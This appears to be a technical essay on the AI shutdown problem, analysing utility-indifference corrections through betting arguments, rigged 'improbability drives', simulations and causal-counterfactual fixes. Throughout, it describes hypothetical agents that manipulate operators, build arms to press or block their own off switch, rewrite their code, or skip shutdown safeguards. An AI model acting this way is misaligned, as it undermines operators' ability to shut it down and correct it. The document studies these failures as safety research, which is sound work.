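With p = 0.5, an agent that stands to win 1 or lose 19 loses in expectation but still has an even chance of coming out ahead. Repeating the bet on the same button doesn't make a loss more likely, because a single press settles all the bets together. Bets on separate buttons do average out. If 100 agents, each with its own button, accept this bet and the presses are independent, together they expect to lose 900. They come out ahead only if operators press fewer than five of the buttons, and the chance of that is less than one in 10²³.

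A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. They will therefore pay $0.51 for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they spend $1.02 to get back $1.

Nobody can make an agent lose money both with and without a press if the agent has one coherent set of as-if probabilities, trades with nobody else, and makes only pure bets. Such an agent accepts a bet only if its expected value, calculated with r, is not negative. The expected values of accepted bets add up, so the total is not negative either. A package that lost money both with and without a press would have a negative expected value for any r, so the agent cannot have accepted it. This is one half of a theorem that Nau and McCardle state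 for any finite number of states. The other half is that an agent safe from sure losses must bet as if by some probability distribution.

The argument covers r = 0. The corrected agent assigns probability 0 to a press and 1 to no press, which sum to one as the rules of probability require. For bets on other events, such as the result of an audit, it uses probabilities conditional on no press, which also satisfy those rules. However badly it bets, it never loses in the unpressed worlds. The nearest anyone can come to a Dutch book is to ask for its pressed-world resources as a gift. The agent is indifferent and might agree. If it does, it cannot gain and will lose if there is a press.

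Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, calls an agent "exploitable" only if it will accept a guaranteed loss. A quasi-exploitable agent has a milder fault, which is that it will pay a fixed price to avoid a risk no matter how small the risk becomes. The corrected agent has a similar fault, since it takes a fixed gain no matter how large the possible loss becomes. Bales doubts that anyone could easily make money from a quasi-exploitable agent. If a stranger promises infinite value in return for £100, the agent has to consider that the stranger may be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere. These doubts give the corrected agent little protection, because it makes the promise and receives its unit immediately, while the buyer has to worry about being paid.

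### Corrections that change overnight

An agent may become vulnerable to Dutch books if its preferences change over time in a way that someone else can predict. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a bettor who sells a wager for 50 cents and later buys it back for 60. With a small side bet added, the bettor loses two cents however things turn out.

Utility indifference can produce such changes because the correction term has to be updated as the agent's prospects change. Arbital's article reports an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein that both ways of handling these updates are bad. If the agent plans with today's correction but will use a new one tomorrow, it disagrees with its later self. If the utility function includes all the later corrections from the start, the agent no longer cares how well it does under US.

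Someone could exploit the disagreement by selling the agent a device today and buying it back tomorrow for less. Suppose that the agent expects 10 units of UN if it keeps running and that shutdown is worth 0 before the correction, so today's correction is 10. Tomorrow it will receive news that either raises the 10 to 20 or lowers it to 0, with equal probability. After the news, there is a 0.5 probability that someone presses the button. Under today's correction, a press after good news would replace 20 units with 10. A device that blocks the button after good news is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 to the agent today, and it buys one for 2. Tomorrow its correction will change to 20 or 0 to match the news, so it will be indifferent to a press and will sell the device back for 0.01. It loses 1.99 whatever the news is and whether or not anyone presses the button.

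The seller's plan works only if the agent does not look ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bettor can always avoid a sure loss by refusing to bet. An agent that foresaw the resale would not buy the device, but it would have a reason to rewrite its own code so that the correction stayed at 10. If it did, the operators would have an agent that resists the button after good news.

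An agent that plans with a fixed correction weighs pure bets properly. Today's correction is constant across the worlds where the off switch is pressed, so r equals p if US counts the resources at stake as UN does. Including the later corrections removes the disagreement and this kind of Dutch book, but it also returns r to zero. Soares and colleagues' correction includes them, since it has a separate value for every partial history. A designer who chooses it avoids a possible sure loss over time but accepts expected losses with no upper limit.

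### Bets that nobody offers

Bales notes that an agent can also lose when nobody is trying to exploit it, because outside events may lead it into a bad series of choices. The corrected agent made a bet of this kind when it skipped the safeguard on the construction machinery, and the warehouse agent makes three more in the examples below. In each example, UN counts the losses, and p is 0.1 whatever the agent chooses.

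The agent can pay a firm 1 unit to take over the cold store if the agent is ever switched off, which would save food worth 200. This cover is worth 0.1 × 200 = 20. An ordinary UN-maximiser would buy it whenever p was above 0.005, but the corrected agent never buys it.

The agent also needs to borrow 1,000. One lender asks for 1,050 back whether or not the agent is shut down. Another asks for 1,040 if the agent is still running, but treats a shutdown as a default and takes a building worth 5,000. With a 10% chance of shutdown, the second loan costs 0.9 × 1,040 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,436 in expectation, which is 386 more than the first. The corrected agent takes it anyway, because it repays 10 less if it keeps running. The lender does not have to know about correction terms. It may only have noticed that this customer never objects to clauses about shutdown.

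Another case is a plan that fails if interrupted. Suppose the agent has to move its stock records to a new system. It can overwrite the old records as it goes, or make a copy first, which takes 2 units of extra work. If a shutdown interrupts the overwriting, the agent loses records worth 500. An ordinary agent makes the copy if p, the probability of a press during the move, is above 0.004, but the corrected agent overwrites the records even then.

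*Human Control* notes that utility indifference also gives an agent no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only while shutting down. If the equipment has any scrap value, the agent gains by selling it.

Each of these losses may be small, but they all occur together if the button is pressed. If the agent saves 1 unit by skipping each of 1,000 precautions, and each omission loses it 50 units after a press, it gains 1,000 units without a press and loses 50,000 with one. At p = 0.1, its expected loss is 0.1 × 50,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 4,100 units. The operators discover the problem when they press the button, probably because something else is already wrong.

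Operators may also become reluctant to press the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt call an agent cautious if a human can always shut it down without expecting net harm. They include this among their conditions for safe shutdown because an agent can otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If shutting it down would do enough damage, even an attentive human has reason to leave it on. Because the corrected agent is indifferent to its button, it gains nothing by putting its operators in this position, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either.

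### What limits the losses

The agent's wealth limits its trades. If it controls 10,000 units in the pressed worlds, it can back at most 10,000 claims, so at p = 0.3 its expected loss is at most 3,000 units. Wealth is a much weaker limit on the bets that nobody offers, because an agent can destroy things it doesn't own. For example, construction machinery left running after a shutdown can injure bystanders even if the agent could never compensate them.

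Competition between buyers also limits the agent's losses. The middleman paid 1 unit for claims that resell for 300, and a rival could offer 2. The corrected agent always prefers more to less in the unpressed worlds, so it would take the better offer, and enough rivals would push the total close to 300. If p is 0.3, the agent then loses almost nothing in expectation. But it still sells everything it has in the pressed worlds, which leaves nothing there for its operators. Competition also can't reduce the loss when the agent omits a precaution, because no buyer is involved.

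A buyer must also be able to collect. The debt falls due after the button is pressed, when the agent is shutting down or already off. The agent may have no reason to pay under US, and its operators may refuse to pay for it. A careful buyer will therefore ask for a deposit. The agent will agree if the price covers what it loses by having the money tied up in worlds where the button isn't pressed, so deposits make these trades more expensive but don't end them. Physical losses, such as the spoiled food and the vanished records, happen without anyone having to enforce a contract.

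Operators could forbid the agent from betting on its shutdown. A narrow ban would stop the sale of claims, but not the earlier wager on the audit or a loan with an unfavourable default clause. A broader rule requiring a person to approve every contract would catch the loan if that person read the terms. Neither rule would prevent the losses that occur when the agent fails to buy insurance or copy its records.

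Bales adds that an agent loses nothing from exploitation that never happens. An exploiter must know about the weakness, want to use it and have the means, and even then may find lying or threats easier. This is a fair reason not to worry too much about middlemen, although anyone who has read a published design already knows the weakness. Bales also argues that losses without an exploiter justify protecting the agent only against cases likely to arise naturally. The corrected agent faces many such cases, including most of those involving precautions that matter only after a shutdown.

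A comment on the forum post *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* argues that a solution to the shutdown problem should not make the agent less capable, and counts bad bets as a loss of capability. Restrictions that bar the agent from borrowing or signing contracts also make it less capable.

Operators may be able to use the exchange rate to remedy even the unoffered bets, if they can identify them. The agent will trade away its interests in the pressed worlds for almost nothing, and the operators can offer it that trade. If the agent loses 2 units by copying the records, they can offer it 2.01 units of something UN counts to make the copy, and it will accept. They have to check the copy, however. Whether it can be restored matters only after a press, so the agent will do only as much work as it needs to pass inspection.

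## Bets the agent can rig, and the random event meant to stop them

In the bets considered so far, the agent took the probability of a press as given. Audere builds this restriction into the sane pure bets condition, which compares only actions that give the press the same probability and requires the agent to prefer the one with higher expected UN. But an agent that can reach its own button, or influence the people who press it, can rig a bet by arranging for a press to follow whenever something else goes badly. The corrected agent then counts an unlikely win as certain, which is a worse mistake than ignoring a possible loss.

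### The lottery ticket

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if its probability depends on the agent's policy. They cite a 2014 analysis by Benja Fallenstein of what goes wrong when rewards depend on such an event. In Fallenstein's example, the agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that will press the agent's shutdown button unless the ticket wins.

Suppose the ticket costs 1 unit of UN, pays 1,000,000 and wins one time in 10 million. An ordinary UN-maximiser values it at 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and doesn't buy it. The device makes the plan worse for this agent, because it makes shutdown nearly certain without changing the odds of winning. The corrected agent ranks its actions by E[UN | no press; a1], the expected UN given that the button isn't pressed. If nobody else will press the button, it stays unpressed only when the ticket wins, so the agent values the plan at 1,000,000 −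 1 = 999,999. It would assign the same value if the ticket won one time in 10 trillion.

The correction term produces this result. After a losing draw, the device presses the button, and the agent receives the UN it could have expected without a press. Since the button goes unpressed only when the ticket wins, the agent gets the value of the jackpot as compensation for losing. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a device an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent acts as if it could make any event happen, however unlikely, by arranging for the button to be pressed if the event doesn't occur.

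The device need not be perfect. Let w be the chance that the ticket wins and d the chance that the device fails to press after a loss. Given no press, the probability of a win is

w / (w + (1 − w) · d).

With w at one in 10 million, a device that fails one time in a hundred raises this probability to about one in 100,000. The ticket is then worth about 10 − 1 = 9 to the agent, so the agent buys it. The agent breaks even when the device fails one time in ten, so almost any working device is good enough for this ticket. A device that fails one time in 10 million raises the probability to about one half, so the agent has a reason to make the device as reliable as it can.

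### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues give a smaller example. A coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch, or it can first build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, the absence of a press tells it nothing about the coin, and the expectation is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If it builds the arm, the button stays up only after heads, and the expectation becomes

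1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent therefore builds the arm, and would give up almost 5 units to build it. In reality the coin still lands tails half the time, so the agent has given itself an even chance of being shut down.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the corrected agent will not give up any UN just to change the probability of a press. Distracting the operators makes a press less likely without changing how well things go in the worlds where there is none. The arm changes which worlds contain a press. It moves the bad ones to the pressed side, where the correction compensates for them, and so raises the average in the worlds without a press.

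The agent can do this without changing the probability of a press. Suppose the operators already plan to toss their own coin and press the button if it lands tails. The agent could get them to use its coin instead. The probability of a press is 0.5 either way, and if UN counts the coin's result whether or not there is a press, expected UN is also 5 either way. The corrected agent values the swap at 10 and will give up 1 unit for it, which lowers expected UN from 5 to 4. This violates the sane pure bets condition, although the bet is rigged.

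The same reasoning can lead the agent to prevent a press. If someone else has built an arm that presses the button after heads, the button stays up only after tails, and the agent's expectation is 0. Removing the arm raises that expectation to 5. Soares and colleagues point out that people could have the same effect as this arm. Operators who don't trust UN may intend to shut the agent down if it obtains something that scores very highly under UN. The agent then has an incentive to modify the operators so that they would no longer shut it down in that case.

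An agent that cannot reach the button can also get its operators to press it, by committing itself to do something destructive whenever it gets a disappointing result. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints material from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that terrifies its user after every setback. Setbacks then coincide with presses, and since the agent acts as if presses cannot happen, it also acts as if setbacks cannot happen.

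Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks an act by how good the news of having chosen it would be. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Building the arm has no effect on the coin, but once the arm exists, an unpressed button is news that the coin landed heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but leave the details to later work.

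### Fixed weights and the asteroid

Giving weight to the pressed worlds is not enough to stop the agent from rigging bets. The design that gives UN a fixed weight of 0.75 and US a fixed weight of 0.25 does weigh them, which limits the agent's losses on pure bets. But the agent can still rig bets, because it works out UN conditional on no press before applying the weight.

Arbital's article on Armstrong's method shows this with an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of its button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Suppose that a strike costs 1,000 units under both UN and US. If the agent does nothing, the strike is equally likely with and without a press, and the agent values its prospects at

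0.75 × (−990) + 0.25 × (−990) = −990.

If it ties the button to the asteroid, there is no strike in the worlds without a press and always a strike in the worlds with one. The value becomes

0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1,000) = −250.

The agent acts as if it had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%, and would give up as many as 740 units to get control of the button. Getting control does nothing to stop the asteroid, may take resources from a real attempt to deflect it, and ensures that the agent shuts down just as the asteroid arrives. Similarly, the agent would treat any lottery ticket as having a 75% chance of winning.

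These figures fit the earlier formula for the largest expected loss per unit of possible gain, (p − r)/r, except that the agent now sets p itself. If it arranges for the button to be pressed when its ticket loses, p rises to almost 1, and with r at 0.25 the ratio comes close to its maximum of 3. Suppose the ticket pays 1 unit and hardly ever wins. The agent will pay up to 0.75 for it, and at that price its expected loss is about 0.75 for a possible gain of 0.25. On a pure bet, the weight of 0.25 might be close to the true probability of a press, but an agent that can rig the bet will move the true probability to where the fixed weight is most wrong. The formula also leaves out the loss from the shutdown itself, which the agent has now made nearly certain.

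### The gamble in simulation

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) puts the gambling arm into a simulator, where the agent runs a car factory. In each time step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, worth 2 points each until someone presses the button and −2 afterwards, or 10 electric cars, worth 1 point each throughout. The people in this world press the button at the end of the sixth step, because by then they have decided that petrol cars are a mistake. The agent does not learn, but knows exactly how its world works and searches through every possible course of action. The simulation is therefore useful for testing what a utility function rewards, though it is a poor guide to how a trained system would behave.

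For the gambling test, Holtman switched off the agent's other means of influencing the button press and added one new action, available only in the third step. This action lets the agent build the arm at no cost and then gamble. If it wins, it produces 20 cars instead of the usual 10. If it loses, it produces none and the arm presses the button. Holtman tested five different probabilities of winning on three agents: one with no correction, one with a version of the 2015 correction, and one with Holtman's own correction. The 2015 version goes back one step and computes what the agent could have expected from its last action, while Holtman's starts from the state of the factory when the button is pressed.

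| Chance of winning | No correction | 2015 correction | Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.4 | declines | gambles | declines |
| 0.5 | declines | gambles | indifferent |
| 0.6 | declines | gambles | gambles |
| 0.7 | gambles | gambles | gambles |

The agent with no correction gambles only at 0.7, because losing also brings the press forward by three steps. Holtman's reward values account for this threshold. Ordinary production earns 20 points in the third step and a win earns 40. After a loss, the agent builds electric cars instead of petrol cars for three steps, which costs it 10 points a step. The simulator multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, so the total cost is 10 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = 24.39. With a chance w of winning, gambling pays if

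40w − 24.39 × (1 − w) > 20,

which means w must be above about 0.69.

The agent with the 2015 correction gambles every time, as Soares and colleagues' analysis predicts, because it compares 40 points with 20 and ignores the chance of losing. Holtman's correction compensates the agent for the petrol cars it can no longer build after the press, but not for those it lost by gambling, which are already gone when the calculation starts. An agent with Holtman's correction therefore compares 40w with 20, where w is the chance of winning, and gambles only when w is above 0.5.

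Holtman still counts this as a failure when the chance of winning is 0.5 or more, because the agent may then cause its own button to be pressed. But in the simulation the arm takes no resources to build, and the agent cannot gamble without it. Holtman argues that the agent would leave the arm out if it could take the same gamble without it and building it used significant resources. That is right for Holtman's correction, which gives the agent nothing for having the arm, but those conditions would not be enough to stop the agent building it under the 2015 correction. At a 0.3 chance of winning, the gamble in that step is worth 12 points without the arm and 40 with it, so the agent would give up as many as 20 points, all of its ordinary output, to build the arm rather than carry on as normal.

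Holtman ran the test mainly to check that the simulator reproduced failures others had predicted. The results are best read as confirming the arithmetic in a model with more than three steps.

In the simulations without the gamble, the 2015 correction failed for another reason. The agent was certain that the people would press the button at the end of the sixth step. The correction depends on the utility the agent could expect if they did not press it, which is undefined when the press is certain. Holtman had the simulator use zero instead, so the correction did not balance the two utility functions, and the agent went back to lobbying for a later press. Armstrong had warned in 2010 of a division of zero by zero, and this was one reason for tying shutdown to a random event that the agent can never predict with certainty.

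### A shutdown signal that sometimes fails

In Armstrong's version, the signal from the button travels along a wire and has a small chance of not getting through. Fallenstein turned this into a formal model with the same three steps as before. The agent's observation now has three parts. The first, s, is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. The second, x, is the result of the random event. It is 1 if a signal would get through, which is very likely, and 0 otherwise. The third, y, is everything else the agent observes. The agent switches to US only if s and x are both 1.

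The utility function equals UN if s = 0 or x = 0. If both are 1, it equals

US − E[US | s = 1, x = 1; a1] + E[UN | s = 1, x = 0; a1].

The penalty is the same as in the 2015 correction. The bonus is now the UN the agent could have expected if someone had pressed the button and the signal had been lost, rather than if nobody had pressed it.

To find what the agent maximises, take the three possible cases. Without a press, it expects E[UN | s = 0; a1]. If there is a press and the signal is lost, it expects E[UN | s = 1, x = 0; a1]. If there is a press and the signal gets through, the two US terms cancel and leave the bonus, which is also E[UN | s = 1, x = 0; a1]. Both cases with a press have the same value, so the chance that the signal gets through drops out. With p as the probability of a press,

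E[U; a1] = (1 − p) · E[UN | s = 0; a1] + p · E[UN | s = 1, x = 0; a1].

The agent now weights the pressed worlds by their full probability p, but it evaluates them all using only the few in which the signal is lost. Suppose the signal is lost with probability λ, whether or not there is a press. The agent then acts as if the probabilities were those in the third column. The last two columns give an example with p = 0.3 and λ = 0.01.

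| Case | True probability | As-if probability | True, in the example | As-if, in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No press, signal would get through | (1 − p)(1 − λ) | (1 − p)(1 − λ) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| No press, signal would be lost | (1 − p)λ | (1 − p)λ | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Press, signal gets through | p(1 − λ) | 0 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Press, signal lost | pλ | p | 0.003 | 0.3 |

The agent ignores the case in which the shutdown works and scales up the case in which it fails by a factor of 1/λ to compensate. That factor is 100 here, but a designer who wants the button to work reliably would choose a much smaller λ. Fallenstein uses 10^−100, which makes the factor 10^100.

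### Which bets come out right

A bet that pays g if nobody presses the button and loses L if somebody does, whether or not the signal gets through, is now worth

(1 − p) · g − p · L

to the agent. This is exactly what it is worth to an ordinary UN-maximiser, so the as-if probability of a press is p. At p = 0.5, the agent values the paperclip bet at −499,999.5 and declines it.

The improbability drives stop working too, as long as x is independent of the lottery and the coin. If the agent buys the ticket and builds the device, it gives the winning worlds a weight of one in 10 million and the losing ones the rest, so the plan is worth −0.9. With the arm, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as without it, so the agent won't build the arm if doing so loses any utility. After tails, the agent's compensation now comes from worlds where the coin landed tails, the arm pressed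 the button and the signal was lost.

Bets on a completed shutdown are another matter. If a bet pays g unless the agent actually shuts down, and loses L if it does, the agent values it at

(1 − p) · g + p · g = g,

because the only case in which it loses has an as-if probability of zero. It accepts such a bet at any odds, just as the agent with the 2015 correction did.

Most bets in ordinary planning are of this kind. The warehouse agent of the previous section still takes the loan under which it loses a building if it shuts down, and still counts the cost as 1,040. If the lender rewrote the clause so that the press itself counted as a default, even when the signal was lost, the agent would count the true expected cost of 1,436 and choose the other loan. Operators could therefore make some contracts safer by tying them to the press. They cannot do this with physical losses. The agent loses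 stock records when it stops halfway through overwriting them, but in the worlds where the signal fails it doesn't stop, so it still sees no reason to make a copy.

The same seems to be true of the safeguard on the construction machinery. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but it doesn't in Fallenstein's model. The formula for E[U; a1] does not include US, so the agent still leaves out a safeguard whose only benefit is a higher US after a completed shutdown.

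### The businessperson's deal

Fallenstein shows how the agent could ruin itself by trading on the difference between its as-if probabilities and everyone else's. The agent finds a businessperson who owns ten times as much as it does and offers a deal. The agent will make sure someone presses its shutdown button. If the signal gets through, the agent gives the businessperson everything it owns, and if the signal is lost, the businessperson gives everything they own to the agent.

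Suppose the agent owns 1 million units, the businessperson owns 10 million, and the chance that the signal is lost is 10^−100. The true expected value of the deal to the agent is

10^−100 × 10,000,000 − (1 − 10^−100) × 1,000,000,

which is a loss of 1 million units in all but name. The businessperson, who uses the true probabilities, expects to gain the same amount and agrees. The agent values the deal at +10 million. Once a press is certain, all its weight is on the case in which the signal is lost, and there it wins. After the signal gets through and it has lost everything, the correction gives it the utility of having won.

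This works only if the agent arranges the press. If nobody presses the button, the as-if probability that the signal would be lost is the true one, 10^−100, and the agent values a bare wager on x at about −1 million. A press raises that as-if probability to 1. With such a partner available, the agent would give up almost 10 million units to have someone press its button, which violates the requirement that it have no incentive to cause a press. Armstrong's correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the signal gets through after a press, but the agent still cares whether the button is pressed if something it values depends on x.

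The model has a technical problem because its bonus conditions on a press of the off switch, and some actions may make a press impossible. Fallenstein considers a variant that avoids this problem, but it too gives the agent a wrong probability distribution and a reason to offer the same deal.

### What the random event has to be like

The repair works only if x is independent of everything else the agent observes and the agent cannot influence x. If it can, the improbability drive comes back. For example, the agent ensures that the button will be pressed, buys a lottery ticket, and builds a device that blocks the signal only if the ticket wins. The agent judges the whole plan by the worlds where the signal is lost, and in all of those worlds it has won the lottery.

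A very reliable button makes this easier. Suppose the ticket wins one time in 10 million, the wire fails by itself with probability 10^−100, and the agent's device blocks the signal after a win with some small probability b. Given that the signal is lost, the probability that the ticket won is approximately

10^−7 · b / (10^−7 · b + 10^−100).

Even if b is only 10^−90, this comes to 10^−97 divided by slightly more than 10^−97, or about 0.999. A device that would practically never work is enough to make the agent act as if it were almost sure to win the lottery. If the wire failed one time in a hundred, the agent could block the signal after every win and still act as if its chance of winning were only about one in 100,000. However, the shutdown button would then fail one time in a hundred. The protection would also disappear if the agent could repair the wire after a losing draw, since a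 lost signal would again mean that it had won.

Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment, as the random event, so that its probability stays constant and the agent cannot predict the result. If x means that the signal arrives, the agent can change x by cutting the wire, which it cannot do if x means the result of the measurement. With the second definition, though, the operators also need the agent to act on a press when the signal has not reached it. Fallenstein's model uses the second definition and treats x as a separate event that the agent observes directly.

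With x independent and beyond the agent's influence, Fallenstein could not find a way to build an improbability drive, but did not prove that there is none. Within the three-step model, part of the answer follows from the formula. If x is independent of s and y together, then learning that the signal was lost says nothing about y, and

E[UN | s = 1, x = 0; a1] = E[UN | s = 1; a1]

for any UN that depends on the press and on y but takes no account of x, provided that the agent goes on pursuing UN after the press. The right-hand side of the formula for E[U; a1] then becomes the ordinary expectation of UN for an agent that no press will ever stop. Such an agent gains nothing by tying the button to a coin, a lottery or an asteroid.

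The argument does not cover a UN that depends on x, and engineers cannot rule out that dependence by shielding the measurement. The agent can create it without changing the result, by finding someone to sign a contract whose payout depends on the result. Anyone who believes the true probabilities can promise the agent a fortune if the signal is lost, at almost no expected cost. The agent can then press its own button and act as if it already had the fortune.

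## Setting the button by intervention: causal counterfactuals

The improbability drives of the previous section work because an unpressed button is evidence about the coin or the lottery. A causal counterfactual removes that evidence, because the agent considers what would happen if an outside intervention kept the button from being pressed, rather than what the world is like given that nobody pressed it.

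*Human Control* uses causal models in which a function sets each variable according to its direct causes and some random noise. To condition on no press, the agent keeps every function and discards the cases in which the button goes down. To compute do(no press), it keeps all the cases and replaces the button's own function with the constant "unpressed". This may change anything the button affects, but the coin, the arm and the operators' intentions come before the button, so their probabilities stay the same. The supposition do(press) works the same way, with the constant "pressed".

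In the coin example, heads is worth 10 and tails is worth 0. Under do(no press), the arm still swings after tails, but the button doesn't move, and the coin still lands tails half the time. Building the arm is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, so the agent will not give up anything to build it. The lottery ticket with its device is worth −0.9, as it is to an ordinary UN-maximiser.

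A disagreement in the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* depended on this difference. One commenter imagined three equally likely scenarios. In two of them, one with a press and one without, both utility functions give 0. In the third, the agent controls the button itself, and the outcome is worth 6 under UN and −6 under US. If the agent plans to leave the button up in the third scenario, UN averages 3 over the scenarios without a press and US averages 0 over those with one. If it plans to press, the averages are 0 and −3. Both averages are higher if the agent leaves the button up, so the commenter expected it to manipulate the button. The commenter then agreed that these averages come from conditioning. Under do(), both averages include all three scenarios, so UN averages 2 and US averages −2 whatever the agent plans to do with the button.

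The intervention has to cover the whole evaluation. Another comment describes a formula from Nate Soares that uses do() only in the terms it adds. The agent receives UN + E[US | do(press)] if the button isn't pressed and US + E[UN | do(no press)] if it is. Suppose that US ignores the coin. With the arm, the agent gets the real 10 on heads and 5 in compensation on tails, an average of 7.5. If it only watches, it gets 5. The agent would still give up almost 2.5 units to build the arm, because it keeps its actual winnings and receives an average when it loses.

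### A die that overrides the button

In 2016 Jessica Taylor described how a rare random event could stand in for the intervention. A hidden three-sided die can land on a, on b or on neither. On a, which has a small probability ε, an invisible mechanism keeps the button up however hard anyone pushes. On b, which also has probability ε, a mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise people decide. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility function is

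U = q · [die = a] · UN + (1 − q) · [die = b] · US.

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. Since the die is independent of everything else, a roll of a has the same effect as do(no press), and a roll of b the same effect as do(press). The expectation is therefore

E[U; a1] = ε · ( q · E[UN | do(no press); a1] + (1 − q) · E[US | do(press); a1] ).

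ε multiplies every option equally, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices, and the designer can make it as small as they like. The true probability of a press, p, does not appear. Nothing anyone does to the button makes a difference on a or b, so the agent gains nothing by pressing or guarding it.

The agent still obeys the button. A press rules out a, and if the die landed on neither a nor b, the agent gets zero whatever it does. Only b affects its choice, so it pursues US. A person almost certainly pressed the button, but the agent behaves as if the mechanism had. It must not see the die, because if it knew that neither mechanism had operated, all its options would be worth zero and it would have no reason to shut down.

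*Human Control* calls the method causal indifference and finds that it improves on the 2015 correction. The agent prepares for shutdown because no penalty cancels US. In the construction example, the safeguard lowers UN by 1 and prevents a loss of 1,000 units of US, so the agent includes it if (1 − q) × 1,000 is greater than q, which is true for any q below about 0.999. For the same reason, the agent avoids building successors that ignore the button. The two expectations are also defined when a press is certain, unlike the 2015 correction.

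Carey and Everitt also give an example in which the agent manipulates its human. The manipulation brings a gain under the normal utility function, but as a side effect the human may not request a shutdown they want. The agent does not seek this side effect but has no reason to avoid it. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the agent down would have given 0.

### Betting on the press with different weights

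Suppose that US counts whatever is at stake in the same way as UN. A bet that gains g without a press and loses L with one is then worth

q · g − (1 − q) · L

to the agent, up to the factor ε. Its as-if probability of a press, r, is therefore 1 − q.

Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. Such a q also makes the agent accept bad bets again. The paperclip bet gains one paperclip or loses a million. At q = 0.9999999 the agent values it at about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and accepts. The largest loss the agent will risk for a gain of 1 is q/(1 − q), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. The designer cannot set q to exactly 1, because US would then have no weight and nothing would make the agent shut down.

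If q is fixed at 0.9, the agent risks at most 9 to gain 1. If p is 0.5, its expected loss is then at most 4 per unit of possible gain, by the earlier loss formula. If q instead equals the true probability of no press, 1 − p, then r equals p and the agent correctly prices bets that depend only on the press.

None of this helps if US does not depend on the stake. In Carey and Everitt's theorem, US only penalises the agent for failing to shut down, so that agent would take the paperclip bet at any q.

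John Wentworth's design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* has no explicit q. Everitt described it in a comment as closely related to Taylor's. The agent contains two subagents, one maximising UN under do(no press) and the other US under do(press). Each can veto an action, and the agent then takes a default action instead. Each is sure that the button will end up in the state it assumes, so they agree that whichever turns out right will control the agent afterwards. Wentworth says that the combined agent's probability for the press would mostly reflect the subagents' relative bargaining power. So r depends on how the designer sets up the negotiation, and there is no reason for it to equal p.

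Wentworth is least confident that the agent will leave the button alone, because outsiders with ordinary beliefs might give it a reason to interfere by betting with it. A simple payment might be enough. Suppose an outsider has bought claims that pay out if the button is pressed, at 0.3 each, from ordinary traders. The outsider can then offer the agent 0.01 to press its own button. Both subagents act as if pressing had no effect, so neither has a reason to refuse.

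### Finding the right weight

Setting q to 1 − p is circular, because p depends on what the agent does, which depends on q. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor addressed this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) by looking for behaviour that remains best given the press probability it produces.

Arbital's article on Armstrong's method first considers a version that conditions on the button, and shows that the agent may never settle on a plan. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of striking and the button has a 10% chance of being pressed. By planning to press the button if and only if the asteroid strikes, the agent seems to cut the chance of a strike to 10%. But this plan makes a press 99% likely, and then the opposite plan, to press if and only if the asteroid misses, seems to cut the chance of a strike to 1%. That plan makes a press only 1% likely, so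 the agent goes back to the original one.

Olah and Taylor's actual proposal uses interventions and lets the agent randomise. Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions, B the state of the button and C the outcome. They define

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The action A, drawn from a distribution d, affects only the button, while a separate action A′, drawn from d′, affects everything else. A distribution d is stable if no d′ scores higher than d when d governs the button. A standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that a stable distribution exists.

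Olah and Taylor's example has four actions:

| Action | Is there a press? | Utility given no press | Utility given a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes, by people | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, and with the button unpressed it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it makes them, people press the button, and with it pressed the agent would do better to shut down. The stable solution is to choose each action half the time. The probability of a press is then 0.5, and the agent values both actions at 5. It actually gets zero every time, because it shuts down when nobody has asked it to and makes paperclips when people press the button. In a ten-step version, where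 people press the button after eight paperclips, a commenter calculated that the agent expects 50/9 units, or about 5.6, and receives 10/9 on average.

These agents use the correct overall probability of a press but ignore how it depends on their actions. Another comment reduces the problem to a guessing game. The agent chooses 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and also chooses 0 or 1, and the agent wins 1 if the two differ. The opponent always matches the agent's choice, so the agent never wins. If the agent ignores its influence on the opponent, it picks at random and values the game at 0.5.

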